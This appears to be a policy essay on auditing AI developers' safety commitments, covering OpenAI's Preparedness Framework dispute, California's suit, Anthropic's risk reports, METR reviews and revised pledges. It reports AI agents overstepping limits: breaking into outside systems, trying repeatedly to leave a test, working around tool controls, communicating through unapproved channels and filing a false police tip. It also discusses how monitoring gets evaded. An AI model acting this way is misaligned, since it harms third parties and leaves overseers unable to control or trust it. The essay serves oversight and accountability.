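OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous they could be, and this was the first model the company placed in the "high" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards to keep any such model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release. SB 53 had made the framework binding a month earlier, so a breach would also have broken the law.

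OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had stated this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts to judge that the model lacked it.

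Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

All of this is known from OpenAI's own documents. Because the framework and the safety report were both public, anyone could do part of an auditor's work by comparing them. But outsiders could not determine whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because the answer depended on internal tests and judgements that they could not repeat.

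The claim of ambiguity has some basis. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 decisions, and the team named vague wording as a core reason. But vagueness benefits the company that wrote the promise. In the running example, the regulator has to audit 40 percent of the time to deter skipped work. If a court has an even chance of accepting the developer's reading of an unclear rule, the expected penalty halves and the regulator has to audit 80 percent of the time.

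California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such silence is normal for a prosecutor, but it kept other developers from learning how the state interprets an unclear framework.

### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, his office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". The office calls this a public nuisance and a violation of the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

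California's unfair competition law applies to every business in the state, so Bonta's case does not have to depend on the wording of a safety framework. He can rely on a general duty not to mislead or endanger the public, whereas the Midas Project had to find a specific written commitment that OpenAI had broken. But he has to prove what the company knew and what it should have foreseen. The law's civil penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Matching the $20 million gain in the running example would take 8,000 violations at the maximum penalty.

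The promises in this case were also more general. OpenAI's leaders had written that their "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". Outsiders could not see how the company isolated its models during tests, and the weakness in that isolation became visible only after the models attacked another company.

Before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and acknowledged that its agents had worked around technical controls and communicated through channels it had not approved. It promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and much more spending on ways to intervene quickly. Outsiders will have as much trouble checking this promised effort as they had checking its earlier safety effort.

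Bonta's office had served a subpoena in September as part of a wider investigation of security incidents at OpenAI. In November, the office said that the company had not answered its detailed questions and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", and it asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. The state therefore depended heavily on the company and on people who knew what had happened inside it, even though it had legal powers to demand evidence.

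A company's public account of an incident can help a prosecutor, so a developer may respond to the suit by writing shorter accounts of later incidents. In Wagner and Knoepfle's enforcement model, the company admits its lapses because the penalty for a concealed one is much higher. A prosecutor could apply the same principle by seeking a smaller penalty when the company reported promptly. This matters most for incidents with no outside victim, which are easier to conceal, since OpenAI could hardly have kept an attack on another company secret for long.

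### What Anthropic's public risk report left out

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. In the report for August 2026, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low. Outsiders could read a redacted version, and METR reviewed the internal one.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

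A developer's correct conclusion about risk is therefore poor evidence of its safety effort. If its models were harmless mainly because they were weak, the same safety work might not make a stronger model safe.

The review also shows how redaction can distort the public record without any intention to mislead. A responsible company has a reason to withhold an account of how its monitoring failed, because the details could help a thief or a model evade that monitoring. An account of monitoring that worked is usually less useful to an attacker, so a company that redacts only for security will tend to remove evidence of its weaknesses. One review cannot show how large this effect is, but it gives a regulator a good reason to read the internal version.

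METR reached a similar split verdict in November, after a review with much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for this ability since the previous report. Judging whether Anthropic kept its promise therefore requires first working out which threshold applied.

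METR changed none of the October review's conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. It had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators, and it expected later reviews to have different terms. In November, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. This right lets METR tell readers when a public review is incomplete, although they still can't see the missing evidence.

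### Incidents that Anthropic found late

In 2026, Anthropic published several accounts of its models doing things they should not have done. The accounts also show how long the company took to notice.

| | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A model attacks an outside computer system** | January | August | September 9 |
| **A model sends a false tip to the police** | July 18 | September 28 | October 9 |

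On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a further set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

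The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model accidentally disabled the system it was supposed to attack and tried eight times to leave the exercise. It then attacked a stranger's machine, gained administrator access and viewed someone's personal information. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the four sessions each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An alarm within an hour could have limited the damage.

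Anthropic found the fourth case itself because it had to put its records in order for outside investigators. In the audit game, an audit raises the chance of detection because the auditor finds things. A regulator's audits could also raise it by leading developers to find incidents themselves as they prepare.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder cases. Anthropic's models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data by working around a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a limit in one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

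In the most embarrassing case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about the murder, it submitted a message saying that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms.

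The police system marked the message as spam, and no investigator received it. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the message. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the company told the police in the week of its public report, so roughly another week passed after the discovery before it notified them.

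This delay does not appear to have broken any written promise. Anthropic had promised to publish safety information with each new model and risk reports every few months, but neither commitment set a deadline for telling someone affected by an incident. California's 15-day deadline applies to critical safety incidents, which probably don't include a message in a spam folder. A regulator that checked only compliance with the framework might therefore have found nothing wrong.

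Anthropic replied that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It left most of the organisations unnamed, at their request and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's complaint that the company sent Congress a letter blaming the break-ins mainly on the faulty setup and not on misaligned goals, and later withdrew it. In his reply, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledged mistakes.

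### Changing the promise

An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its safety framework will find no violation if the company has first weakened the framework's requirements to allow that conduct. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

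Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with version 3.0 in early 2026. Calvin objects that the new version abandons the promise to slow down or stop if the company cannot show that the risk is under control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He thinks the most important parts are the regular risk reports, a published plan for future safety work, and a requirement that senior leaders and the board approve large advances in capability. The policy also lists rules that Anthropic would like every developer to follow, but it does not commit the company to follow them alone.

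Anthropic published a second document, a "frontier compliance framework", to meet its duties under SB 53. Calvin also objects that this document is weaker than the company's scaling policy and contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. If only the weaker document has legal force, a developer can put its more ambitious promises in a document that prosecutors cannot enforce.

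OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the decision and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI reasoned that the danger to the public depends on the whole industry, so one company's restraint may achieve little.

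Google DeepMind has strengthened its framework in some ways and weakened it in others. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to the risks the framework covers. The institute also asks the company to reverse its retreat from commitments to pause, and says it remains unclear who, apart from senior executives, could stop a release.

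A variant of the game with partial effort shows why the freedom to revise matters so much. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the regulator audits 80 percent of the time, with a penalty of 100 and a detection probability of one half. Each unit of promised work that the developer leaves out then carries an expected penalty of *adF* = $40 million, which is enough to secure full effort. Now let the developer lower its own standard, at a cost of *C* million per unit in bad publicity and lost staff. It can do less work either by breaking its promise or by lowering it, and it chooses the cheaper way. Its effort is therefore

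*e*\* = min(*adF*, *C*)/40,

up to a maximum of 1.

If *C* is 10, the developer lowers its standard to a quarter of the full work and meets it exactly. The auditor reports perfect compliance, although three quarters of the work is missing. The developer's effort doubles if *C* doubles but stays the same if the penalty doubles. A high penalty for breaking a framework therefore does little if the framework is easy to weaken. SB 53 requires only a published justification for weakening it, so *C* depends mostly on whether employees, customers and the press care about the change.

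Developers can reasonably argue that a framework has to change as knowledge does. Thresholds often refer to particular tests, and a test stops being informative once every new model passes it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. A company that could never revise its framework would have to keep using such tests, and it could not easily add new dangers to the framework, as Google DeepMind did. It would also promise less at the start, so a high *C* discourages ambitious new promises even as it protects existing ones.

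Amodei defended the changes to Anthropic's policy as necessary flexibility. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he added that the company can raise industry standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier, and he listed decisions that cost it money. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in hacking. A four-month delay is better evidence of effort than a promise, because outsiders can see it and competitors can exploit it. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's choices were costly, but thinks that other considerations compelled it to make several of them.

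This defence justifies replacing a bad test much better than it justifies dropping a pledge to pause. New knowledge about measurement can show that a threshold was in the wrong place, but it doesn't by itself show that a developer should continue after crossing a well-placed one. The argument for continuing is about competition, and it amounts to the claim that the gain from skipping, *g*, has become too large for the developer to be expected to keep its old promise.

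The timing of a revision can help outsiders judge whether a company changed a rule to suit a particular model. A company that changes a threshold before training its next model can't yet know exactly what that model will do, but one that changes or clarifies a rule as it releases a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, already knows which interpretation the model would satisfy. A regulator could require developers to state, with each revision, whether any existing model would have breached the old version. It could also let stricter rules take effect immediately but delay weaker ones until the next model. Companies could still correct mistakes in their rules, but they would gain less from weakening a rule to fit a model they were about to release.

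### Violations that nobody reports

Every case here reached the public because a company published something, an outside reviewer gained access or a model harmed someone else. Violations that left none of these traces are missing from the record. The number of published incidents is

true incidents × share found × share disclosed,

and outsiders usually know none of the three. Suppose that one developer has 10 incidents in a year, finds 8 and publishes them all. A second has 40, finds 8 and publishes 2. The second looks four times safer, although it had four times as many incidents.

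Comparisons over time have the same weakness. When auditors in Gujarat became more honest, the share of readings they reported as above the pollution limit doubled, while the true share fell. A rise in published AI incidents could come from worse conduct, more use of AI agents, better searches or greater candour. Anthropic says its October report was part of an effort to publish such accounts more often, so at least some of the increase in 2026 probably reflects greater candour.

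None of the four cases concerns xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the companies with failing grades in the safety index. This does not show that they kept their promises better than OpenAI and Anthropic did, because companies that promise and publish more give critics more to check.

Anthropic's searches show that even a company's own knowledge can be incomplete. After finding the fourth break-in, it searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Few companies have described a search that large, and the result is reassuring about obvious break-ins. But the first stage would have missed incidents that left no sign of internet access, and the second would have missed the kinds that Claude tends to overlook.

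Some failures also do not appear in test transcripts. The blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use, and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. The company had not noticed the gap when it wrote the earlier assessment, so a regulator that asked about the filters during those months would have received an honest but wrong answer.

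In its registration statement for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour, IBTimes UK reports. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that there were hidden incidents. According to Mint, an expert told Reuters he suspected that leading companies had had other incidents that they had not detected or not disclosed. This is a guess, but the delays in Anthropic's own record make it plausible.

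Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by asking developers to report the size and method of each search along with its results. They could also measure the share of incidents that a developer finds. An auditor might plant 50 artificial incidents in the developer's records without telling the monitoring team. If the team found 30 of them, or 60%, and also found 12 real incidents that year, the auditor could estimate that there were about 20 real incidents in total. The estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to spot than planted ones, which is likely when a model tries to hide what it is doing.
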